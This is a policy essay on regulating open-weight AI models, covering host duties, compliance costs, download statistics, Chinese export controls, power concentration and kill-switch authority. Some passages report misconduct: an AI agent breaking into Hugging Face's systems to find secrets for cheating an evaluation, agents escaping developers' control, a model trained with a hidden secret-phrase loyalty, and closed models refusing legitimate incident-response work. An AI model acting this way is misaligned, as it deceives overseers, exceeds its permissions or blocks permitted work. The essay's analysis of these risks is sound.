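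Separate estimates for different groups are therefore more useful than one average. The following figures are again invented for illustration:

| Group | Hosted share | Within the jurisdiction | Stays | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 80% | 70% | 75% | 42% |
| Casual wrongdoers | 90% | 70% | 60% | 38% |
| Determined criminals | 30% | 70% | 10% | 2% |

Duties on hosts could reach a casual wrongdoer, such as a teenager who wants to harass a classmate, almost as often as they reach honest users. He uses whatever is cheap and easy to find, and he may not own a powerful computer or know that another host has weaker checks. These duties would hardly ever reach an organised group that planned to avoid them. The argument for host duties is therefore much stronger for common, low-skill misuse than for rare catastrophes, which probably require more determination. It would be stronger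 for catastrophes too if the ability needed to cause them existed only in models that were expensive to run, because even a determined group would then need a supplier of computing power.

The duty may not stop everyone it covers. If hosts' classifiers and staff caught half of the casual wrongdoers among their customers, the duty would stop 19% of all casual wrongdoers, not the full 38% it covers. Some of those caught would then try another host.

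### Many hosts or one switch

Opponents of central control could object that licensing hosts would recreate it. If the government ordered every licensed host to drop a model or a group of customers, people without their own hardware would lose access, much as users did under the Fable 5 suspension order. That order also cut off users in allied countries without warning, as the University of Surrey noted when it announced a paper by Rogoyski and Woodward on dependence on American AI.

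Defenders of host duties can reply that with many competing hosts, no single company could cut off everyone's access to a model. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, customers could not get it anywhere else. If one of fifty hosts stopped offering GLM-5.2, its customers could move to another the same day. A host that raised its prices or blocked too many harmless requests would also lose business. Anyone who distrusted all fifty could still download the weights and run the model themselves, if they could pay for the machines.

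Being able to switch hosts easily protects honest customers from an unfair host, but it also helps criminals. If each of 20 hosts independently has a 90% chance of turning away a particular criminal, the chance that at least one accepts him is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. To prevent this, hosts could share a list of banned customers, much as Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information. Once one host banned a criminal, the other 19 would refuse him too, unless he had another identity. They would also refuse an honest customer whom the first host had banned by mistake. The 20 companies would be making one decision about who may use the model, and a government that controlled the list would have something close to central control over access.

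A scheme could avoid some of this by letting each host decide ordinary complaints itself and sharing only bans for serious offences, with reasons and a right of appeal. This would stop fewer criminals than sharing a full list. Users would also be better protected if any business that met published standards could become a host, because new hosts could replace those that failed their customers. Competition would give users little protection if a regulator approved only a handful of hosts, and high compliance costs could keep the number just as low.

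Putting the duties on cloud companies would probably concentrate control more than putting them on hosts. Many hosts rent their machines, so a few large cloud companies could shut down dozens of hosts by withdrawing the hardware. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The fewer companies at a chokepoint, the easier it is to enforce a rule there and the more users one bad decision affects. Hosts seem the better choice for screening prompts because they can read the prompts and are easier to replace. Cloud companies are better placed to check customers who rent whole servers, because those customers don't go through a host.

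### Data that would settle the matter

Hosts and cloud companies already have much of the information needed to replace the invented percentages. Hosts could report how many requests they process for each open-weight model and which countries their customers come from, without revealing anyone's prompts. Cloud companies would find it harder to count the rented machines that run such models, but they could ask a sample of customers. Measuring use on private hardware would require surveys, which would miss people who wanted to conceal what they were doing.

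Police and security companies could provide the most useful figures on harm. Whenever they find that a criminal used an open-weight model, they could record whether it ran on a host, a rented server, the criminal's own computer or a hijacked machine. A few hundred cases would show whether serious offenders depend on companies that a government can regulate. Criminals who used hosts would be over-represented, because hosts keep records that help the police to catch them. The figures would therefore give an upper estimate of the share of criminal use that duties on hosts could reach.

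A host could measure how many users identity checks drive away by introducing the checks for a randomly chosen half of its customers. If each half contained 10,000 customers, and the misuse classifiers had previously flagged 1% of them, the host could compare about 100 flagged customers in each group. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as 50% leaving with checks and 20% without, but not a difference of five percentage points. The host would also need to know where the customers went. It could work with other hosts to compare encrypted payment card records and count how many flagged customers had opened accounts elsewhere, but this would not show how many had downloaded the weights.

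## What compliance would cost open-source developers

A host can add the cost of identity checks to its prices, but most people who publish open models charge nothing and never deal with their users. They would have to pay for checks out of other income or stop publishing. Researchers have measured how widely people use open models, but most claims about how regulation would affect these models are predictions, often from companies it would also affect.

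### From base model to last user

A few organisations train base models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. Training one generally takes more than 99% of the computing, so adapting it takes little, as Howard explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). His example is Dolphin, a version of Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 that its makers fine-tuned for about 0.03% as long as Alibaba had trained the original. Fine-tuning changed the model's answer about detention camps in Xinjiang from one that called the reports a lie to one that described the camps.

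A volunteer might then compress Dolphin to fit a home computer, and a small company might build a customer-service tool on the compressed version. Individuals and informal groups do much of this work. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Companies' models made up 69% of downloads up to 2022 but 37% in 2025, while the share from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

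The small company relies on a licence that Alibaba wrote, but it has signed nothing with Alibaba, and neither Alibaba nor Dolphin's makers know that it exists. Licence terms can also change before a model reaches the company. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models, found that restrictive commercial licences tend to be replaced by permissive ones, or by licences like the GPL. Longpre and colleagues found that 31% of downloads in 2025 were of models with no documented licence. If a law made Alibaba write a duty into its licence, the small company might still receive a copy of the model without that duty attached.

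### Where each duty breaks the chain

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten conditions that a licence must meet to count as open source. Five of them affect user controls:

- **Clause 3:** people may modify the program and distribute their versions under the same terms.
- **Clause 5:** the licence must not discriminate against any person or group.
- **Clause 6:** it must not forbid any field of use, such as business or genetic research.
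- **Clause 7:** everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights without having to agree to a further licence.
- **Clause 10:** the licence must not depend on a particular technology, which rules out requiring users to click "I agree".

Many developers whose models are only open-weight still use licences written for open-source software. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases and 29% of American ones carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

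A developer that uses such a licence can still check identities on its own download page, because the definition governs only the licence. It cannot require those users to check anyone they share the files with. Even the first round of checks could be expensive. *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (Brooks, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 had over eight million downloads in one month of 2024. If there was one person for every ten downloads and each check cost $1, Meta would have spent over $800,000 on checks that month.

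Identity checks would also interrupt software that downloads models automatically. Longpre and colleagues mention vLLM, a program for running models, which fetches a small model during automated testing. Somebody would have to register and store a credential for each such program. Developers already restrict access to a few popular models, including Llama, but gated models accounted for only about 3.6% of downloads.

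Monitoring would require servers and staff that a publisher does not otherwise need. Brooks, then head of public policy at the image-model developer Stability AI, compares it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The comparison is imperfect, because AI models can help someone plan a cyberattack and paper cannot, but monitoring would still be a practical problem. A five-person project might receive usage records from 100,000 installations, each handling 50 requests a day. If software flagged one request in 10,000, staff would have to read 500 a day. At two minutes each, this would take almost 17 hours, about a full working day for two of the five members.

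Revocation conflicts with open licences in two ways. First, some licences grant permanent rights, as Apache 2.0 does for copyright, although the Open Source Definition does not require this. Second, the definition forbids licences that let a developer cut people off because of who they are or what they use the model for. A government can still prohibit a use directly. According to the Open Source Initiative's notes, a licence may remind users to obey export laws but may not include those restrictions in its terms.

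The uncertainty that GitHub and its allies feared from revocable licences would grow with each developer added to the chain. If Alibaba could revoke Dolphin's licence, the small company might lose permission to use its own product because of something Dolphin's makers had done. It would have to investigate every developer earlier in the chain or choose a base model with an irrevocable licence.

Howard would avoid these conflicts by regulating deployment, meaning the running of a model as part of a system, rather than release. Alibaba would have no obligations for publishing Qwen, and the small company would be responsible for its customer-service tool. This would remove almost all of a publisher's costs, but also any requirement to test what a model can do before publishing it. Howard argues that weights cause no direct harm until somebody runs them. For the most dangerous models, regulating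 at that point would be too late, because people can run private copies without telling a regulator.

### A large laboratory and a five-person project

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a law requires every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, which costs $250,000 a year, and to maintain an identity-checking system, which costs $350,000 including legal advice. Each identity check costs another $1.

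| | Large laboratory | Five-person project |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $5 billion | $750,000 |
| Testing, identity system and legal advice | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Users checked | 2 million | 100,000 |
| Cost of individual checks | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Total | $2.6 million | $700,000 |
| Share of budget | 0.05% | 93% |

The project would have $50,000 left to pay five people. It could save money by sharing services. If Hugging Face ran one identity system for 500 projects, each would pay $700 a year instead of $350,000, and this project's total compliance cost would fall to about $351,000, or 47% of its budget. Most of that would pay for testing, which is harder to share because each model needs its own tests. If a public body also tested small developers' models for free, the total would fall to about $101,000. Nearly all of that would pay for individual checks, and the total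 would fall further if a user who passed one check could download from all 500 projects.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees the same problem with Dario Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing, because a well-funded laboratory can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team (*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026). The firm considers an exemption for smaller developers the right solution but does not want AI laboratories to set the threshold alone.

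### Why banks can afford to identify customers

US institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on following financial-crime rules in 2022, or roughly $150 for every American adult. A bank can recover its share through fees and interest. If a customer brings in $200 a year, a $10 identity check costs 5% of one year's income from that customer. A project that gives its weights away earns nothing from a new user, so it would lose the full cost of each check.

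The bank also gets more from its spending on compliance, because it deals with the same customer for years, can compare each payment with earlier ones, and can freeze the account. A developer can't do any of this once someone has downloaded the model.

The $40.7 billion figure measures spending and does not measure how much crime the rules prevented. A money launderer needs a bank to accept each new payment, whereas someone who wants an open-weight model needs only one copy. Banking rules are therefore a better precedent for hosts, whose customers come back, than for people who publish weights.

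### What the usage figures measure

People use open models on a large scale, so a fall in open releases could harm them considerably. Researchers measure this use in different ways. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models and counts every request for a model's files, after filtering unexplained spikes from the older data. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day and, for the shares below, include only models less than a year old. Hugging Face published its own figures in a spring 2026 report, which the Manhattan Institute quotes. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own figure, which is much larger.

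| Source of the count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Year to August 2025 | Chinese models 17.1% of downloads, American 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Year to February 2026 | Chinese models 41%, American 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | Chinese models 1.15 billion downloads, American 723 million |
| Alibaba | Six months to August 2026 | Over 3 billion downloads for its own models |

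Chinese models are ahead in all three independent counts, but the totals are not comparable. Lambert and Brand counted downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models over more than two years, and Alibaba claims three times as many in six months. Alibaba also claims over 300,000 derivative models, while the Manhattan Institute reports 151,448. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that downloads are an imperfect measure of use but find the same trends in other data.

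Two economists, Nagle and Yue, have tried to estimate the monetary value of open models using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and handles about 1% of world spending on inference. According to MIT Sloan's summary, buyers could have saved 70% between May and September 2025 by switching to open models. They may have had good reasons not to switch, such as the cost of changing their software. OpenRouter may also be unrepresentative. Longpre and colleagues decided not to use its data because it covers a limited range of models and users.

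Longpre and colleagues cite research that gives closed models 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Open models would then have 20% of use and 5% of revenue, so their revenue per unit of use, relative to closed models, would be

(5 / 20) / (95 / 80) ≈ 0.21.

Someone who had to switch from an average open model to an average closed one would pay nearly five times as much, though the closed model might be better.

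Some of the research on economic benefits comes from interested parties. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) presents a review that Meta commissioned while it was one of the main publishers of open weights. Meta's funding is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though it does not make the review wrong.

Prices also don't reflect the work that closed models refuse to do. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Mishcon de Reya says authorised security testers often meet the same refusals, and suggests giving accountable professionals fuller access to closed models. Such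 access would reduce the loss if open models disappeared, except for work on data that must stay on the user's own machines.

### Releases that developers withheld

There are few clear cases of a developer withholding weights because of regulation. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its forthcoming Llama models that handle images as well as text in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Llama 3.2 licence, published that September, barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using those models, although they could use other companies' products that contained them. Meta's complaint mainly concerned data-protection law and training on Europeans' posts. A large company will therefore withhold a model from a market because of legal risk, but Meta was not responding to a duty to identify or monitor users.

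The governor vetoed California's SB 1047, so there are only predictions of its effects. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued in July 2024 that the bill could stop Meta from publishing its largest models, because cautious lawyers would advise against accepting responsibility for modified versions. Brooks, who worked for a company with an interest in the outcome, went further and predicted that few developers, if any, would release open models.

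Companies also withhold models for their own reasons. In autumn 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. It cited security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. If SB 1047 had been in force, its critics could easily have blamed the law for Meta's decision to withhold Muse Wonder.

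### Whether size thresholds spare small developers

Supporters of regulation reply that small developers would be exempt, since the main duties apply only to models that took a great deal of computing to train. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

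6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23.

That is about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than 1% of SB 1047's. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads they track. Thresholds would therefore not directly affect most popular models.

A model's successors may still cross a fixed threshold. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Understanding AI put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2024. If Meta had used four times as much computing a year later, and prices had fallen by 30%, the new model would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations and cost about $106 million, exceeding both of SB 1047's thresholds. Brooks expected growth of this kind to bring harmless models under the law. Understanding AI also raised the possibility that developers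 would learn to train powerful models for less than $100 million, in which case the law would cover nobody.

A developer who is exempt from the rules can still depend on one who is not. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that 23 of 40 government-backed model projects built at least partly on somebody else's open weights. Companies can also make small models from large ones, as Meta made the 30-billion-parameter Glimmer from Muse Spark. If publishing large models became too risky, a company could keep them closed and still publish the smaller ones. A hobbyist would lose little, but a start-up that needed a near-frontier model for confidential data would lose much more, because a small model might not be good enough and a hosted one would require sending the data away.

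If the makers of large models stopped publishing them, existing weights would keep working but gradually become outdated. Meta's recent history gives some idea of how developers would respond. In August 2024, 44% of new derivatives were based on Meta's models. Meta then published few new models, and by February 2026 its share had fallen to 11%, while Qwen's had reached 69%. Total downloads in Lambert and Brand's data rose sixfold in the last year of that period. Regulation did not cause this shift, and Qwen also attracted developers by improving quickly. Still, the shift suggests that small developers can cope when one company withdraws, provided another publishes comparable models. They would have less choice if every large company faced the same duties.

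Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. To keep American companies publishing open-weight models, the Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable ones on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks.

### Replacement by models from other countries

Brookings predicts that if American rules penalised open-weight models, other countries would take the lead in them. Users could switch to the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, or to those of the French company Mistral, which recently released a trillion-parameter model. The easier it is to switch, the less the rules would burden small developers, who would mainly have to adapt their software. But the rules would also improve safety less, because an attacker could download the same foreign models. The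 claim that open developers would switch to Chinese weights therefore contradicts the claim that American rules would deprive them of advanced models.

Foreign governments may not allow these exports indefinitely. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness in AI but also for "security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concluded that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

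On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. As Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that met any one of these tests:

- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard for qualities such as intelligence or use.

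Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the first test. The draft would also ban exports of AI that is highly successful at carrying out cyberattacks or escaping from a controlled environment. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, including those they had begun but not completed, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

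Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's draft would require licences for the weights of leading models but leave access through websites and programming interfaces unrestricted. This is almost the reverse of the American approach, which exempts published weights but allowed the suspension of a hosted model.

The effect on open models would depend on how officials handled the licences. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined procedures, such as "automatic licensing", for open-source AI. Colville asks whether this would just add paperwork or give the government a new means of control. Either way, developers abroad could keep using K3 because its weights are already public, but Moonshot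 might need permission to publish K3's successor.

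## Whether open release limits concentration of power

People who argue that open release keeps a few companies or governments from controlling AI mostly cite the power a developer gives up by publishing a model. Most objections are that the developer keeps other powers, such as deciding whether to publish a successor, and that other large organisations own chips and data centres.

### How open weights could limit power

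Users of an open-weight model can leave a supplier more easily. The industry letter that Microsoft published in July says organisations do not want to lose "the knowledge and capabilities they build over time". A hospital that has spent a year fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own records can move the result to another host. If it had fine-tuned a hosted model, the result would have stayed on the provider's machines. According to ForkLog, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that online platforms profit mainly from a monopoly on the interface, which outsiders can weaken by building compatible alternatives. An AI host could do the same by accepting requests in the format of a leading closed service, so that customers would not have to rewrite their software.

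Open weights also prevent any one party from cutting off every user's access, which avoids the "single points of failure" that worry the signatories. This seems the most certain of the benefits that supporters claim, because it requires only a copy of the weights and a machine to run them on. The drawback is that nobody can stop the copies in an emergency.

The signatories also expect open models to lower prices by creating competition among developers, cloud companies and chip-makers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", according to The Indian Express. A closed provider cannot charge much for summarising emails if a free model does it equally well, but it can charge a great deal for a task that only its model can do. White House adviser David Sacks calls the leading closed labs a "duopoly" in revenue, according to SiliconANGLE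 (2026). If closed models earn 95% of revenue, free alternatives have not yet stopped a few companies from earning most of it.

Another claimed benefit of open release is that outsiders can inspect the model. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) warns that whoever controlled a secret model that people used for all their reading and writing could shape their beliefs and censor them at will. People who have the weights can run as many tests as they like without the developer knowing, and can be sure that the model has not changed between tests. They can also change what they dislike, as Dolphin's makers did with Qwen's answer about Xinjiang. But nobody can read a model's aims directly from its trillions of weights. Amodei also disputes the signatories' claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards.

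Finally, countries and citizens can keep some AI capability of their own. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, finds that few governments expect to become self-sufficient in AI. Governments want guaranteed access to foreign models and a fallback of their own, possibly a modified open model. The workshop took place five days after the Fable 5 order, which raised concern abroad mainly about the United States having a "kill switch", rather than about what the model could do.

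### Howard's argument about unequal access

Howard wrote in response to a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models. He argued that such rules would create the danger they were meant to prevent:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, any more than they could guarantee this for a computer or a pen.
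2. Regulators who insist on safety will therefore allow the public only a restricted service.
3. People inside the companies will still have the full model, which can do much more.
4. They will use it to build better models, and their lead will grow.
5. Anyone who wants to compete will try to steal the weights, train a model of their own or get a senior position at a company that has one.

In Howard's view, this leaves the most powerful technology with rich organisations and successful thieves. A licensing board would not solve the problem, because deciding who may build leading models could make the board the most powerful group in the world.

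Later events support parts of this argument. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few selected partners. Chinese laboratories used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. The evidence for a growing lead is weaker. Howard points out that Google has used AI to save energy in data centres and to design better neural networks. However, rivals can also use AI in their research, and K3's weights appeared about seven weeks after Fable 5, the leading closed model on one index.

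Howard also expected that people could train large models together over the internet, using the chips in gaming computers. The most capable open models since then have come from companies with large data centres, such as Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot. His alternative to concentrated power therefore still depends on a few companies choosing to publish their models.

### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2

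In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The agent then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it uses a language model to separate serious security alerts from routine ones.

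Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable (Fortune, 2026), but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the log included real attack commands and malicious code. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

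The attacker turned out to be a combination of closed OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to OpenAI, they were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. Another company's closed models had refused to do much of the work of investigating the attack.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using them to investigate when the two companies made contact. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to obstruct the investigation, but a mistaken refusal delays a company under attack as much as a deliberate one, and the company has little time to appeal.

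The case does not fully support Sacks's conclusion that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would perform. If Anthropic removed these safeguards for everyone, its hosted models would also help attackers. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

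Advance approval for fuller access to a closed model would probably have prevented the refusals, but the provider could have withdrawn that approval. Hugging Face also had advantages that many victims lack, including its own powerful machines and staff who knew how to use them. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only a month before. Repeating the analysis with an older open model, and with approved access to a closed one, would show how much the investigation depended on that release.

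### Chips, data centres and the next model

A free model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which were also large and expensive. Computers became smaller and more widely distributed in the 1970s, but AI developers have improved their models largely by using more computing power, data and electricity, so the leading models run in ever larger data centres.

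The owners of those data centres can also do more with the same published weights than organisations with less hardware. Suppose a university has 18 accelerators, enough to run one copy of K3, and a cloud company has 180,000. The company could run 10,000 copies and have them all look for software flaws or design products.

Whether releasing K3 increases inequality between a cloud company and a university depends on what each had before. If the company already had an equally good closed model, the release adds little to its abilities and a lot to the university's. If the company had plenty of chips but no good model, it gains far more than the university. Open release may therefore weaken a leading AI laboratory while strengthening a cloud company or a government with unused computing power.

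Only a few organisations can afford to train a base model, and their decisions affect everyone who builds on one. By February 2026, 69% of new derivative models were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. A large share is not always dangerous. ForkLog reports that Buterin cites Lido, a service that controls 24% of the currency Ethereum's users have locked up to secure the network. He considers it no threat because many independent operators run it and its governance is distributed. He recommends that every serious project plan how to prevent power from building up inside it. Qwen's users have no comparable say, since Alibaba decides whether and how to publish the next version.

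This dependence matters more for some tasks than others. A ministry could use K3 to translate forms for a decade, because that task does not get harder as better models are released. If it uses K3 to defend its computers, however, it has to keep up with attackers, so the same model becomes less useful every year. The Stanford memo makes a related distinction between work that needs only "good enough" AI and work that needs the best. Few countries will need guaranteed access to closed models if open ones stay close to the frontier, but if closed models pull far ahead, the United States could gain a great deal of influence over countries that need them.

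Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and considers it reasonable to want to centralise access for safety. But he objects that a handful of private companies would then decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, rather than openness at all costs. This addresses the shortage of computing as well as weights, though someone would have to choose which researchers could use the machines, and whoever paid for them would have some influence over the choice.

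### Open weights as a business and national strategy

Companies can use free models to sell other products. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Qwen as a way to bring customers to Alibaba's cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify spending about $17 billion a year on new infrastructure. Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released K3. Its licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, which gives Moonshot some power over the hosts that are supposed to compete freely to serve the model.

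Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks the Chinese state benefits in a similar way. She compares open weights with the telecommunications equipment that Chinese companies sold to developing countries on cheap state credit. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion to build a national network, without asking the government to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

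Replacing equipment can be expensive. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, then had to add another $3 billion when approved costs reached $4.98 billion. Sharma acknowledges that weights differ from equipment because a country can keep what it has downloaded. She thinks a country's dependence comes from the chips, cloud services and training around the model, and above all from needing the next release.

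Having a model's weights may not give a country much control on its own, as Malaysia's experience in 2025 shows. The government announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under pressure from the United States. Huawei has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. If those people learn to use only Huawei's systems, their employers will find it harder to change supplier.

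So far the dependence seems shallow. Sharma says adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days rather than years, and developers in Southeast Asia have deliberately built their main regional models on both American and Chinese ones. That could change if Chinese models and chips become more closely matched to each other. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and chips from eight Chinese makers could run its 2026 model on the day it came out.

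American companies have similar incentives. Sharma credits Nvidia with making deals for national AI systems when other American companies avoid such deals, but thinks the deals would make countries dependent on Nvidia. She recommends that the United States offer good open models along with affordable computing and financing. A country could then turn to another supplier, which is how Ethiopia regained some of its bargaining power.

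### Which seizures of power open weights would hinder

Open weights would make some ways of using AI to seize power harder and others easier.

A government might try to weaken its opponents by denying them AI, for example by ordering every hosted service to close the accounts of an opposition party and several newspapers before an election. Open weights would make this harder, because the party could keep using a copy on its own computers. The protection would be weaker if the party relied on a cloud company to run the model and that company had to obey the same order.

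A leader could also use AI to replace people who might refuse to cooperate. Mass surveillance and armed repression have always required many officials and soldiers, and enough refusals can stop them. Open weights would not restore this check and might remove the developer's ability to refuse, because a government can run an open-weight model without the developer's agreement. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* describes how the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for forbidding the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The organisation considers such restrictions essential while laws and oversight are inadequate.

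Even with a closed model, the developer's control may be limited. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April that it has no access to Claude, and no kill switch, once the Defense Department has deployed it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). The company could refuse to sign a contract or supply a new version, but the government could then look for a less demanding supplier. It could do this without open weights, though they make the search easier.

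An insider might secretly train a model to favour one person's orders. If government departments used models from several developers, one insider could not compromise them all. Outsiders with the weights could look for signs of tampering, but they might easily miss a response that only a secret phrase triggers. Developers can train such responses into a model, as OML 1.0 does with its fingerprints. A hidden loyalty in a popular base model might survive fine-tuning in many of its derivatives.

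A company could instead gain power through a lead too large for anyone to compete with, as Howard fears. Publishing last year's models would do little to prevent this. The best current model would help more, but the leading company has the least reason to publish it, so this protection depends on rivals staying close behind.

Wide access also gives power to small groups, some of which could do great harm. Howard replies that most people will use AI to create and protect, and that securing dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, is less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers. But the number of well-meaning people matters less if one attacker is enough. Suppose one in a million users of a model wants to cause a disaster with it and is able to. If the model has 20 million users, 20 of them fit that description, and everyone else can help only if their defences are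 ready in time. A disaster could also concentrate power, because frightened voters might accept emergency powers they would otherwise reject.

### What identification, monitoring and revocation would change

Identifying and monitoring users does not have to stop them from leaving a provider or inspecting the weights, but the resulting records give more power to whoever holds them.

Revocation conflicts with the purpose of open release much more directly. If one party can stop every copy of K3, a country can no longer rely on it as a backup in a dispute with that party. Customers cut off by one host can move to another, but moving doesn't help if access is revoked through the chip or the encryption key. Competition among many developers could still keep prices down under such a system, but users would lose their independence.

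### Who can abuse a shutdown power

Support for shutdown powers grew after AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents in the summer of 2026. In September, California Governor Newsom ordered an expert panel to consider measures including a kill switch for the state, two years after he vetoed SB 1047. The federal AI Kill Switch Act had stalled by then, according to *What is a kill switch* (The Indian Express, 2026). Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

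Four ways of assigning the power would expose users to different kinds of abuse:

| Who holds the power | Who could abuse it, and how | Who could stop the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its managers, by cutting off a competitor or critic | Customers, by moving to another provider; courts, usually afterwards |
| The government, by its own order | Officials, by punishing a company or denying AI to opponents | Courts or the legislature, usually after the shutdown has begun |
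| The government, with a judge's approval | Officials who mislead the judge, or a judge who defers to them | A higher court, if the developer or users can appeal |
| Several holders of shared keys | Enough holders acting together, by refusing to renew | The other holders, if enough remain to renew |

A developer can act quickly and knows its own systems best, but it has commercial interests. It might suspend a rival's account and call this a safety measure. Customers' main protection is their ability to switch providers, so the danger is greatest when no other provider has a comparable model.

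Governments have already used orders of the second kind. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority for the June order plausible but the facts behind it murky. According to a summary of his article in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he is more broadly concerned that the United States has no coherent legal framework for deciding when and by what standard to use this power. EFF, a US digital-rights organisation that challenged controls on encryption software in the 1990s, calls export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse".

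Courts can check such abuse. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) reports that in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a federal district court found the government's punitive measures unlawful and issued a preliminary injunction against them. The case shows that a judge can act before a full trial, although it concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, not a shutdown of the supplier's models. However, the June order lasted only 18 days, and critics did not file the lawsuit against it until the eleventh day. Informal requests, such as the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, are harder to challenge because there may be no order for a judge to overturn.

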